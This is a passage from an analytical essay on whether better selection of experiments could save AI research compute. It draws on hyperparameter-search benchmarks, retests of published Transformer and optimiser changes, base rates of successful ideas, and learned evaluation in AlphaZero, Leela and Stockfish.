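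Random search averaged 0.9873. TPE, a Bayesian method from 2011 that compares where the better and worse past configurations lie, averaged 0.9768. An agent that used an open language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to rewrite the training code averaged 0.9814. The classical methods reached a similar result about four times faster than this agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, the agent averaged 0.9770, about the same as TPE.

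Part of TPE's lead over random search came from avoiding crashes. Random search ran out of memory in 56% of its runs, compared with 11% for TPE. A random search that first estimated how much memory each configuration needed would probably have narrowed the gap.

The best method was a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues call Centaur. It builds on CMA-ES, a program that samples configurations from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that score well. In 30% of runs, a language model receives the distribution's centre and shape, along with recent results, and may replace the configuration CMA-ES chose. In one case it replaced a batch size of 61 with 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to an attention pattern that uses less memory. Centaur averaged 0.9739 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.9785 for CMA-ES alone.

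It is less clear how much of this came from better individual suggestions. In one Centaur search that Ferreira and colleagues examined, the language model chose 88 of the 275 runs, and 6 of those (about 7%) improved on the best score so far. CMA-ES chose the other 187, and 18 of those (about 10%) improved on it.

### How the baseline and target change the factor

The following table gives the main results that the studies express as a saving in runs or time.

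| Method and study | Baseline | Target | Budget | Factor saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive halving (Jamieson and Talwalkar) | Equal training for all | Same low error | 100 configurations | Over 10 |
| Hyperband, image networks (Li and colleagues) | Random search | Same test error | Equal to 50 full runs | Over 20 |
| Hyperband, kernel classifier (Li and colleagues) | Random search | Error that Hyperband reached in 20 minutes | 12 hours | 70 |
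| TuRBO (Turner and colleagues) | Random search | TuRBO's average score | 128 runs | 21.5 |
| Competition winner (Turner and colleagues) | Random search | Winner's average score | 128 runs | 121 |
| Hand-picked default (Rodrigues and colleagues) | Random search without the default | 88.7% accuracy | 1 run | 5 to 12 |
| Classical search (Ferreira and colleagues) | Code-editing agent (Qwen) | Score similar to the agent's | 24 chip-hours | About 4 |

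The competition winner has the largest factor in the table partly because its target was hard to reach. After 128 runs, random search was 24.2 points short of the best known score and the winner was 6.5 points short, or 3.7 times closer. Random search improves so slowly at that stage that it needed 121 times as many runs to match the winner's score. If the target had been the score that random search reached in 128 runs, no program could have saved more than a factor of 16, because runs are counted in whole batches and the first batch used eight.

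The factor is also smaller against a stronger baseline. Dividing the winner's 121 by TuRBO's 21.5 gives 5.6, but this ratio is still in terms of random-search runs. TuRBO improves faster than random search, so it would probably need fewer than 5.6 times as many runs to match the winner.

A method can show a large speedup over random search even when the difference in accuracy hardly matters. Across the 117 datasets in the Hyperband experiments, almost every method's average error was within half a percentage point of random search's. In the tests by Rodrigues and colleagues, random search reached 90.0% accuracy after 40 runs, and two Bayesian methods reached 90.1% and 89.9%. A lab that needed only 90% accuracy would have gained almost nothing from the Bayesian methods.

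A baseline can also understate a method's benefit if it relies on choices that the method has already made. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) let two language-model agents design experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Random draws from the configurations that the agents had proposed scored 0.988 after 50 runs, slightly above the agents' own 0.985, but the agents had already removed most of the bad options. Random draws from the whole space scored only 0.965.

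The size of a speedup also depends on how compute or time is counted. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's classifier test, successive halving and another method used about the same number of training steps, but successive halving finished about ten times sooner. The other method stopped to score its models much more often, about 5,050 times for 100 configurations, compared with 201 for successive halving. Ferreira and colleagues did not count the time language models took to choose configurations, which favours the methods that use them.

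### Why the factors don't multiply

NVIDIA's entry in the 2020 competition took half its suggestions from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize. Alone, these programs saved factors of 21.5 and 16.5. Together they saved a factor of 94, well below the product of the two, which is about 355. The combination helped mainly by avoiding very poor results, since TuRBO sometimes did badly on certain kinds of model. If the organisers had ranked programs by their median score instead of their mean, TuRBO alone would have beaten the combination.

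Two methods often remove the same waste. Suppose a lab has 100 configurations, of which 90 are plainly bad, and each full run takes one unit of compute. Early stopping cuts the compute for a bad run to a tenth, which reduces the total from 100 units to 19, a factor of 5.3. A model of past results that avoids nine-tenths of the bad runs also reduces the total to 19. With both, the lab uses 10 units on the good configurations and 0.9 on the bad ones, a reduction by a factor of 9.2. This is less than the 28 obtained by multiplying the two savings, because the good runs still take 10 units whichever methods the lab uses.

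### Whether the factor grows

The possible saving from early stopping grows with the length of a full run. Let R be the length of a full run divided by the length of the shortest useful run. When training time is proportional to run length, Li and colleagues put the largest possible saving over random search at a factor of R divided by the number of rounds. If each round keeps the best third of the runs, that limit is about 16 when R is 81 and about 104 when R is 729.

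A lab can get close to the ceiling on speedup only if very short runs show which configurations are good. In the Hyperband experiments the ceiling was about 50-fold, and the image networks reached a little over 20-fold. The kernel classifier exceeded 50-fold because its training time grew with the square of the amount of data, so small tests used unusually little compute. Labs that already try ideas in small runs, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3, get much of this saving without automated search.

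Adding configurations increases the speedup only under some conditions. Jamieson and Talwalkar analyzed a case where the configurations' final scores are evenly spaced and the searcher must find the best one. Successive halving then reduces compute by a factor of at least n/(4 log₂ n), with the logarithm rounded up, compared with training all n configurations equally. That minimum is 3.6 for 100 configurations and 25 for 1,000. It grows because extra configurations bring the top scores closer together, and equal training must run every configuration long enough to tell the top two apart. This reason for growth no longer applies if the searcher accepts any configuration that scores within a fixed distance of the best.

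Having more settings to tune can increase or reduce the speedup over random search. Hyperband was only six times faster than random search on a problem with three settings, which Li and colleagues attribute to how easily random search covers such a small space. Standard Bayesian methods, by contrast, do about as well as random search when there are many settings, as one would expect from the lower bounds for smooth surfaces.

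Reported speedups rose from about 10x in 2015 to 121x in the 2020 competition, but each study used different tasks, baselines and targets, so the rise isn't evidence of compounding. The comparison by Ferreira and colleagues is more informative because it tested every method on the same problem. A method from 2011 came close to the top, which suggests that progress in search within a fixed space has levelled off, at least on this task.

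In the same experiments, there are signs that better language models may help more when they can change the code. The code-editing agent averaged 0.9910 with a very small model, 0.9814 with Qwen3.5-27B and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, though Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than Qwen, did slightly worse than Qwen at 0.9826. Centaur scored almost the same with three of these models and improved only with Opus. These differences are uncertain because each comes from three repeats of one task, and the three CMA-ES searches alone ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829.

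### Tuning and choosing ideas

A tuning program searches a list of settings it is given, but a researcher must also decide what goes on the list. In the dashcam experiments, the choice of architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and tuning within an architecture accounted for 6%. On a second collision dataset, architecture accounted for 75%. Li developed the software used in the study, and the study's best scores differ between analyses, from 0.92 to 0.99. The percentages also depend on which architectures were compared, since adding a very poor one would raise architecture's share. Even so, a program that tuned a poor architecture perfectly would have missed most of the available improvement.

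Choosing an architecture from a fixed list is still easier than finding a new one. The best pretrained video model in the dashcam study was one of six options, so random search was bound to try it often. Nobody can list all possible training methods, and a new method has no position on a numerical scale, so a program can't predict its score from those of nearby methods. Someone also has to write the code for a new method before even a short test.

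A program that saves a factor of 20 in tuning might therefore save nothing when choosing between new methods. But good methods may be much rarer than good configurations, which would raise the 1/p ceiling. A predictor that could identify good methods might then save far more than any tuning program has.

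## How often machine-learning ideas work, and why reported gains shrink

The compute such a predictor could save depends on how rare good methods are. Nobody has measured the base rate, p, directly, because researchers rarely record the ideas they drop before testing. Estimates range from about 3% to 30%, depending mostly on where the ideas came from and how strict the checks were.

### Published changes to the Transformer

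In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google (2021) retested dozens of published changes to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. They implemented every change in one codebase and compared it with a baseline model with 223 million parameters. They kept nearly all training settings the same and held either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant.

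Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 (29%) finished with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838. Loss measures how badly a model predicts hidden words in unseen text. Only eight variants (16%) beat the baseline by at least 0.02, which is four times the standard deviation of the loss across five short baseline runs (0.005). Five of those eight are versions of one idea, the gated linear unit, which multiplies two transformations of the same input. Two more are mixture-of-experts designs, which send each piece of text through only part of the network.

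Most of the changes that helped were either small, such as a new activation function, or made the model larger or slower. The rest came from people who developed them in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the retest. This suggests that a change can work in one lab's code and fail in another's. To check for coding mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the versions written for the retest. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

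They didn't retune the settings for each change, which may have hidden some real improvements. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and the best had a loss of 2.265, worse than the baseline's 2.182 after the same amount of training.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 changes, most of them newer, in models of 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model on 12 language tasks and trained the baseline three times to see how much its score varied. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between.

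If 19 changes all had no effect, testing each at the 5% significance level would still flag at least one 62% of the time. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two improvements remained. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of the two failed in all three attempts, so one change out of 19 (5%) passed every check. With so few changes tested, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.1% to 26%.

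The corrected figures may still be too high. The estimate of run-to-run variation comes from only three runs, and most changes were run only once. With so few runs, a useless change has about an 11% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above the baseline, so about two of the 19 would do so even if none worked.

At 3 billion parameters, however, all seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, including two that had shown no clear gain at the smaller size. All seven were compared with the same baseline run, so an unlucky run would have made them all look better than they were. But even the smallest lead was more than four times the standard deviation measured at 1.2 billion parameters, so the strict correction probably rejected some real improvements.

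### Logs of automated research

Published ideas have already worked for somebody, so they should succeed more often than untested ones. Logs kept by AI agents better reflect how often untested ideas work because they include the failures. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, runs it, and keeps the edit if the score improves.

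Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training (2.9%). Together the 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster, or about half a percent each. Garry's List described another run in which the agent kept 29 of 276 changes (10.5%). The rate was similar in one search by Centaur, the hybrid tuning program, where 24 of 275 runs (about 9%) set a new best score.

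Not every kept change was an improvement. A commenter on Hacker News noticed that the last one in Karpathy's plot was "random seed 42 -> 137", which changes only the random numbers a run starts from. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) points out that autoresearch has no outside check on what it keeps. Without repeat runs, lucky results count as successes, which makes p look too high.

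The rule for keeping changes can also make p look too low. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) notes that a similar rule forces its agent to search greedily, one improvement at a time. An idea that helps only in combination with another fails its test and is discarded. Each kept change also improves the baseline that later ideas must beat.

Many of an agent's changes adjust settings, so the logs are weaker evidence about new methods. One user in another Hacker News thread told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project for training small models quickly. The agent then wrote new architecture code, and some of it helped. But the project's contributors had already tested those ideas, so their success rate is little evidence of how often untested ideas work.

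*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a better log of 1,197 trials, in which agents recorded failures as well as successes and could not rewrite the program that scored their work. Rerunning the kept changes from such a log several times on a larger model would give a much better estimate of p.

### Online product experiments

Software companies have measured success rates for far longer. They show a new feature to a random half of their users and compare the two halves. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), then on Microsoft's experimentation team, reported that about a third of the company's tested ideas helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm. The reported success rate was lower for Microsoft's heavily optimised search engine, Bing (Bing, 2013), and Kohavi puts it at 10 to 20%.

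Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) collects failure rates from other companies. Booking.com has reported that nine in ten of its ideas fail to improve the measures it cares about, and Google has reported a failure rate as high as 96.1%. These figures aren't strictly comparable. GrowthBook, which makes A/B-testing software, gives a 10% success rate for Google's advertising business. It also explains that Microsoft's teams refined ideas heavily before testing them, which raised their success rate. A measured p therefore partly reflects how well people selected ideas before the test.

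The comparison is useful because product teams, like AI researchers, build things they expect to work, and most of those things don't. Bing's lower success rate also fits the worry that good ideas become rarer as a product improves. Kohavi adds that features copied from competitors who test carefully succeed more often than a company's own ideas. This supports Denain and Wu's expectation that AI companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. But a web page differs from a training run in many ways, so I give these figures less weight than the machine-learning ones.

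| Sample | Ideas tried | Successes | Rate | Main reasons for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues, any lower loss | 51 | 15 | 29% | Too high: published ideas, single full runs |
| Narang and colleagues, loss lower by 0.02 | 51 | 8 | 16% | Too high: published ideas, related variants. Too low: no retuning |
| Zhao and colleagues, before correction | 19 | 6 | 32% | Too high: published ideas, chance results |
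| Zhao and colleagues, after all checks | 19 | 1 | 5% | Too low: strict threshold, no retuning |
| Autoresearch, shorter log | 276 | 29 | 10.5% | Too high: lucky runs, many small adjustments |
| Autoresearch, two-day run | 700 | 20 | 2.9% | Too low: greedy rule, improving baseline |
| Bing | – | – | 10–20% | Different field, ideas already screened |

For changes that a researcher or an agent would bother to test, a success rate p between 3% and 15% seems reasonable. The 1/p ceiling is then between about 7 and 33, which leaves a lot of room for better selection. Ideas that researchers reject without testing presumably succeed less often, but nobody has good data on them.

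### Why new methods look better than they are

Many published improvements don't hold up against a well-tuned baseline. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs for language models that read text one word at a time. The oldest was the LSTM, from 1997, and the other two were the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates.

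Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM, the Highway Network and NAS with the same Bayesian optimisation program. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard collection of news text, the best published scores in their comparison were 69.0 for an LSTM of similar size, 65.4 for the Highway Network and 62.4 for NAS. After tuning, the LSTM, the oldest design, moved from last place to first with 58.3, ahead of NAS at 59.7 and the Highway Network at 62.2. The gaps between the tuned scores are larger than the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues consider statistically reliable.

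The LSTM had improved by 10.7 and the Highway Network by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the Highway Network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. This is nearly unavoidable with a new method, because people keep adjusting it until it works, then compare it with a baseline that has had much less tuning.

Suppose a new method is identical to the baseline, and each tuning trial of either one gives a score drawn from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The inventor runs 50 trials of the new method and five of the baseline, and reports the best score for each. On average, those best scores are 2.25 and 1.16 points above the mean, so the new method appears 1.1 points better.

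The new method will also win 91% of the time, because the highest of all 55 scores is equally likely to come from any trial, and 50 of the 55 trials are of the new method. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores. If 20 inventors each compared a useless method in this way, about 18 would report an improvement.

Giving both methods 50 trials removes the advantage. If the new method were truly better by 0.2 points, the unfair comparison would show a gain of about 1.3 points and the fair one would show 0.2, a drop of 84%. A reported gain can therefore shrink a lot on retesting even if the new method is slightly better.

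Unequal tuning is only one source of inflated claims. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) studied methods that train a model to place similar images close together. Many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Some started from a better pretrained network than their competitors used. Most chose settings using the test data, and many copied poor scores for the old methods instead of running them properly.

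Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of tuning each, and kept the test data out of the tuning. They then trained each method ten times with its best settings. On photographs of birds, the contrastive loss found a matching image 68.1% of the time, more often than any newer method. On cars, the best newer method scored 85.5% and the contrastive loss 81.8%. On products, the scores were 76.2% and 73.1%. In 13 years, the field had gained a few percentage points on two of the three datasets and nothing on the third.

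### Faster optimisers

Optimisers show the same problem over a longer period. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) listed more than a hundred optimisers and tested 15 popular ones on eight problems. They used four tuning budgets, from a single run with default settings to 75 runs, and four learning-rate schedules. Across 53,760 training runs, no optimiser was clearly best, and Adam, which dates from 2014, was still competitive. Trying several optimisers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them.

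Their largest problems took only a few hours on one old chip, so they didn't show whether newer optimisers help with language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Inventors of new optimisers had typically claimed that their methods trained language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, a version of Adam that most developers use.

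Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they adjusted one setting at a time and kept any value that clearly reduced the loss, until no further change helped. They then found which settings depended on the size of the model or dataset, and retuned only those at larger scales. For models of 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from the smaller runs. When they checked one prediction with a full search, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they could find.

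Each new optimiser's speedup is the estimated amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new optimiser used. No speedup exceeded 1.4 times. The best optimisers, including Muon, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of around 500 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but didn't score better on other tasks, averaging 67.0% against AdamW's 67.2%.

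Weak baselines explain much of the difference from the original claims. Several papers had used AdamW with a learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3. Changing only that rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a larger gain than any new optimiser achieved against the tuned baseline. The inventors of the Sophia optimiser had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best rate for AdamW look much lower than it is with proper shuffling.

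A short test can also pick the wrong optimiser. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls.

Retests can also disagree with each other. A study by Semenov and colleagues, published at about the same time, ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to differences in how much data the models processed at each step. Their extrapolation predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters. Yet the developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, chose a variant of Muon. That is a reason to doubt that the speedup vanishes with size, although it isn't a controlled comparison.

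### What false positives do to predictors

A predictor learns from records of which ideas worked. When good ideas are rare, many recorded successes are false, even if every test is fair. For a test that passes 80% of good ideas and 5% of useless ones, Kohavi calculates that 89% of apparent successes are real if one idea in three works, but only 3.1% if one in 500 does. If 5% of ideas work, a lab that runs this test on 1,000 ideas gets about 40 real successes and 48 false ones.

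These errors limit the accuracy of a predictor that learns only to reproduce the record. In the 5% example, a predictor that forecast every recorded result perfectly would have an accuracy, r, of only 0.58 at identifying which ideas really work. If the record came from comparisons of 50 trials with five, 91% of useless ideas would pass. Even if 98% of good ideas also passed, a predictor that matched this record perfectly would have an r of about 0.05 and be almost worthless for choosing experiments.

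A predictor can do better by averaging over many similar ideas, as long as the errors are random. Suppose 20% of ideas in one family work and 2% in another. With fair tests, the recorded success rates would be 20% and 6.5%, and about 95 results from each family would usually be enough to tell them apart. With the unfair comparisons, the recorded rates would be 92.3% and 91.1%, and telling the families apart would take about 7,300 results from each.

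Averaging results doesn't remove errors that follow a pattern. When researchers tune fashionable methods harder than unfashionable ones, a predictor trained on their results learns to favour methods that are fashionable. Published explanations can also mislead it. Musgrave and colleagues point out that if a gain doesn't exist, the paper's explanation for it must be wrong. A language model trained on such papers would learn the false explanation along with the false result.

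Public retests like these cover only about a hundred methods in total, far too few to train a good predictor from scratch. The leading companies may have larger and fairer records of their own experiments, including the failures that papers leave out. If so, they could train better predictors than anyone working from published research, but outsiders can't check this.

Checking which reported gains are real takes a lot of compute because most real gains are small. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the baseline's average score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 0.2 points, a lab would need about 16 runs each of the new method and the baseline, or about 30 of each if it corrected for testing 19 changes. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many runs.

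Each of those runs took about 16 hours on eight chips, so 16 runs would use about 2,000 chip-hours. Zhao and colleagues did not have enough compute for even the eight extra runs that would have given three results for each of their four less certain improvements. A lab that wants reliable records has to use more of its compute for confirmation runs, which reduces how much compute better selection can save in total.

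### Changes that lasted

Some improvements do survive. SwiGLU, one of the gated linear units that Narang and colleagues tested, reduced the loss from 1.838 to 1.789 with the same number of parameters and almost no effect on speed. RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range, reduced the loss from 1.838 to 1.821 and made each training step about 5% faster. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues included both in their baseline because they had become standard in models such as Llama and Qwen. New ideas now have to beat a design that already includes earlier successes, which may be one reason so few do.

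Mixture-of-experts designs have lasted too. One, the Switch Transformer, had the lowest loss of all the variants in the 2021 tests. It used about five times as many parameters as the baseline but only 5% more computation per step. DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, uses a mixture-of-experts design.

Researchers can find improvements this large without dozens of repeat runs. After an eighth of its training, SwiGLU already led the baseline by 0.055, eleven times the standard deviation of the baseline runs, so one short, fair test would have been enough. A selector that got such ideas tested sooner would be useful even if it ranked half-percent improvements poorly.

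## Learned evaluation in game-playing programs

Game-playing programs are the best precedent for very large savings from learned judgement. Some have beaten opponents that examined thousands of times as many positions. One of them, AlphaZero, learned its judgement in a loop where each improvement helped produce the next. A compounding saving in research would require the same kind of loop.

### How a program searches for a move

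A chess program chooses a move by examining what could follow it. An average position has about 30 legal moves, and each of those allows about 30 replies. Looking six moves ahead, three for each side, therefore leads to about 729 million positions.

Alpha-beta search, the traditional method, skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Suppose the program knows that one move keeps the game level, then finds that a second move loses a rook to a particular reply. It can drop the second move without examining the other replies. This works best if the program examines the strongest moves first. With perfect ordering, it evaluates only about 54,000 of the 729 million positions, or one in 13,500, and still chooses a move as good as if it had evaluated them all.

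A learned policy and value can save even more compute. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates who is winning. If a program followed only the three most likely moves from each position, it would reach 729 positions after six moves. It could score these with the value estimate instead of playing on to the end of the game. But it would miss the best move whenever the policy ranked that move fourth or lower.

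AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, gets its policy and value from one neural network and prunes more cautiously. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, runs many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that the search hasn't evaluated yet. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program updates its averages along the path. In the simplest version, a move's score is

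Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, P is the probability the policy gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position. The constant c sets how widely the program explores. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, used a c of 1.5 in a similar program. With that setting, three moves might score as follows after 100 visits.

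| Move | P | n | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.35 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 (starting guess) | 0.25 |

The next simulation tries B because A has already had so many simulations. C has had none because the policy gives it a probability of only 1%, but its score rises as N grows, so a low probability delays a move rather than excluding it.

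### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, played AlphaZero against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, in 1,000 games. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined about 60 million. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. According to chess24, it lost when it had a thirtieth of the time.

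*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier match that drew heavy criticism. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and lost none, but both programs had a fixed minute per move. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who objected that the fixed minute wasted Stockfish's ability to spend more time on some moves than others, and that Stockfish was a year out of date and had far too little memory. The 2018 match used championship hardware for Stockfish and allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings, which answers most of Romstad's objections.

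Both programs had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which Stockfish can't use. AlphaZero's network does far more arithmetic per position than the handwritten rules Stockfish used at the time. Measured in thinking time, AlphaZero's advantage was between 10 and 30 times, not 10,000. An optimist can reply that research needs this same trade. If a position corresponds to an experiment, AlphaZero used much more computation to judge each one and needed thousands of times fewer.

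### The training loop

AlphaZero learned without any human games. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The current network plays against itself, with 800 simulations before each move.
2. The program picks moves in proportion to the number of simulations each received, and plays on until the rules decide the result.
3. Training adjusts the policy to match the shares of simulations, and the value to match the result of the game.
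4. The updated network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the policy gives a 60% probability to a capture that wins a pawn. The search finds a dangerous reply, so it uses most of its 800 simulations on a quieter move. After training, the policy favours the quieter move before any search. The next search can then use its 800 simulations to examine what follows that move, improving on an answer that previously took 800 simulations to find.

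AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish after about four hours and 300,000 training steps. It seems to have gained much less over the rest of the run, which lasted nine hours and 700,000 steps in total. Its score in their 1,000-game match corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. Frequent draws between strong players shrink Elo differences, but Stockfish has since gained far more than 52 points, so AlphaZero probably levelled off well below perfect play.

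The levelling off is easier to study in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, because a program can play it perfectly on small boards. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each run followed an S-shaped curve from random play to a plateau, and the best networks matched perfect play. On the steep part of the curve, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. Each one-step increase in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

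### Trading training for search

Andy Jones also varied how much the trained networks searched during play, from 1 to 512 positions per move. On a 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. His explanation is that search has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

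At this exchange rate, the factor by which training reduces search grows in proportion to T^1.18, where T is the training compute, because 10^1.18 is about 15. Doubling the saving therefore takes about 1.8 times as much total training. If a fixed set of chips reaches a given saving on day 10, it doubles that saving by day 18, again by day 33 and again by day 59. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though every network helps to train the next. The saving stops growing when the program needs only one evaluation per move.

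Extra training reduces total compute only if the network plays enough games. At the same exchange rate, a tenfold increase in training breaks even when search over all later games would have used about 9.6 times the original training compute without the extra training.

AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours to play 44 million games. The same compute would take about 470 days on the four-TPU machine that AlphaZero used in matches. Averaged over a 1,000-game match, that is 11 hours per game, falling to four seconds per game over ten million games. These figures exclude the compute DeepMind used for experiments to design AlphaZero, which is the kind that better experiment selection would save.

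Learned judgement also replaces shallow search better than it replaces deep search. Braun trained a small network on 3.25 million games, using eight GPUs for 2.5 days, and tested it against Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on the number of positions searched. The table shows which limit gave the closest match at each level of search.

| Braun's searches per move | Benchmark Elo | Stockfish's positions per move | Ratio |
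|---|---|---|---|
| None (one evaluation) | 1,658 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 2,456 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 200,000 | 2 |

The matches were only roughly even, with Braun's program scoring between 44% and 53%. Stockfish 13 also had a learned evaluator, and a larger network might keep its advantage for longer. Still, if research worked the same way, a predictor would replace much of the early screening of ideas but far less of the long comparison between good ones.

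### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed search from play. They took positions from 10 million human games on the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to score each legal move for 50 milliseconds. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the resulting 15 billion scores. To play, the program uses the network to score every legal move once and picks the best.

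The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. It reached only 2299 in a tournament among programs, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had scored its training data. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings run well above those from ordinary chess, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

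Stockfish took the equivalent of 8,864 days to score the 530 million training positions, or about 1.5 seconds each. Even if running the network took no compute, it would therefore have to choose about 530 million moves to save as much search as its training data used. Ruoss and colleagues describe their models as impractically slow, so their result is evidence that a network can learn to replace much of a search, but not that this saves compute.

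The same tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero's method. AlphaZero had a rating of 2470 with 400 simulations per move. Leela had a rating of 2418 when it used only its value network to evaluate the position after each legal move, about 30 positions per move. It came close to AlphaZero's strength with less than a tenth as many evaluations, though its network does more computation for each one. Search was still useful with the better network, since 400 simulations per move raised Leela's rating to 2858.

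Learned judgement can also make a program miss good moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 study of a Leela network, describes puzzles where the network rates the position after the winning move as lost, so the search rarely visits it. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further through self-play without search, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. After the extra training, the network found winning moves that it had originally ranked second or third, but none that it had originally given a probability below about 5%. A version trained only on puzzles solved more of them but lost about 260 Elo points in play. A research predictor could fail in the same way if a lab trained it on a convenient test instead of on whether ideas improve the final model.

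### Stockfish's small network

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers combined learned evaluation with fast search by adding NNUE, a small neural network that runs on ordinary processors and needs only a partial update after a typical move. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on the results of moderate-depth searches, and it made the program about 90 Elo points stronger, even though it roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* equates the gain with about two years of ordinary progress.

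Stockfish's developers used learned judgement to get more from each search, not to search less. Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, according to its release notes. Its successor, released in 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored, and Stockfish's developers say it consistently wins engine championships. Similarly, AI labs with better predictors would probably keep their chips busy and look for more insights.

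### How research differs from a game

The differences between games and research affect how a lab could acquire good judgement more than how much that judgement is worth. The most serious obstacle is the amount of compute each trial takes. During AlphaZero's training, each TPU generated about 1,000 games per hour, whereas one of Hugging Face's standard ablations took about 300 chip-hours. Running 44 million of those ablations would take about 13 billion chip-hours, over 100,000 times as many as all the ablations for SmolLM3 took.

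A research predictor can learn from published work, so it doesn't have to start from nothing as AlphaZero did. People also acquire good judgement from far fewer trials than AlphaZero. VentureBeat reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision. But grandmasters lose to programs like AlphaZero, and AlphaZero is evidence only that millions of games can produce superhuman judgement.

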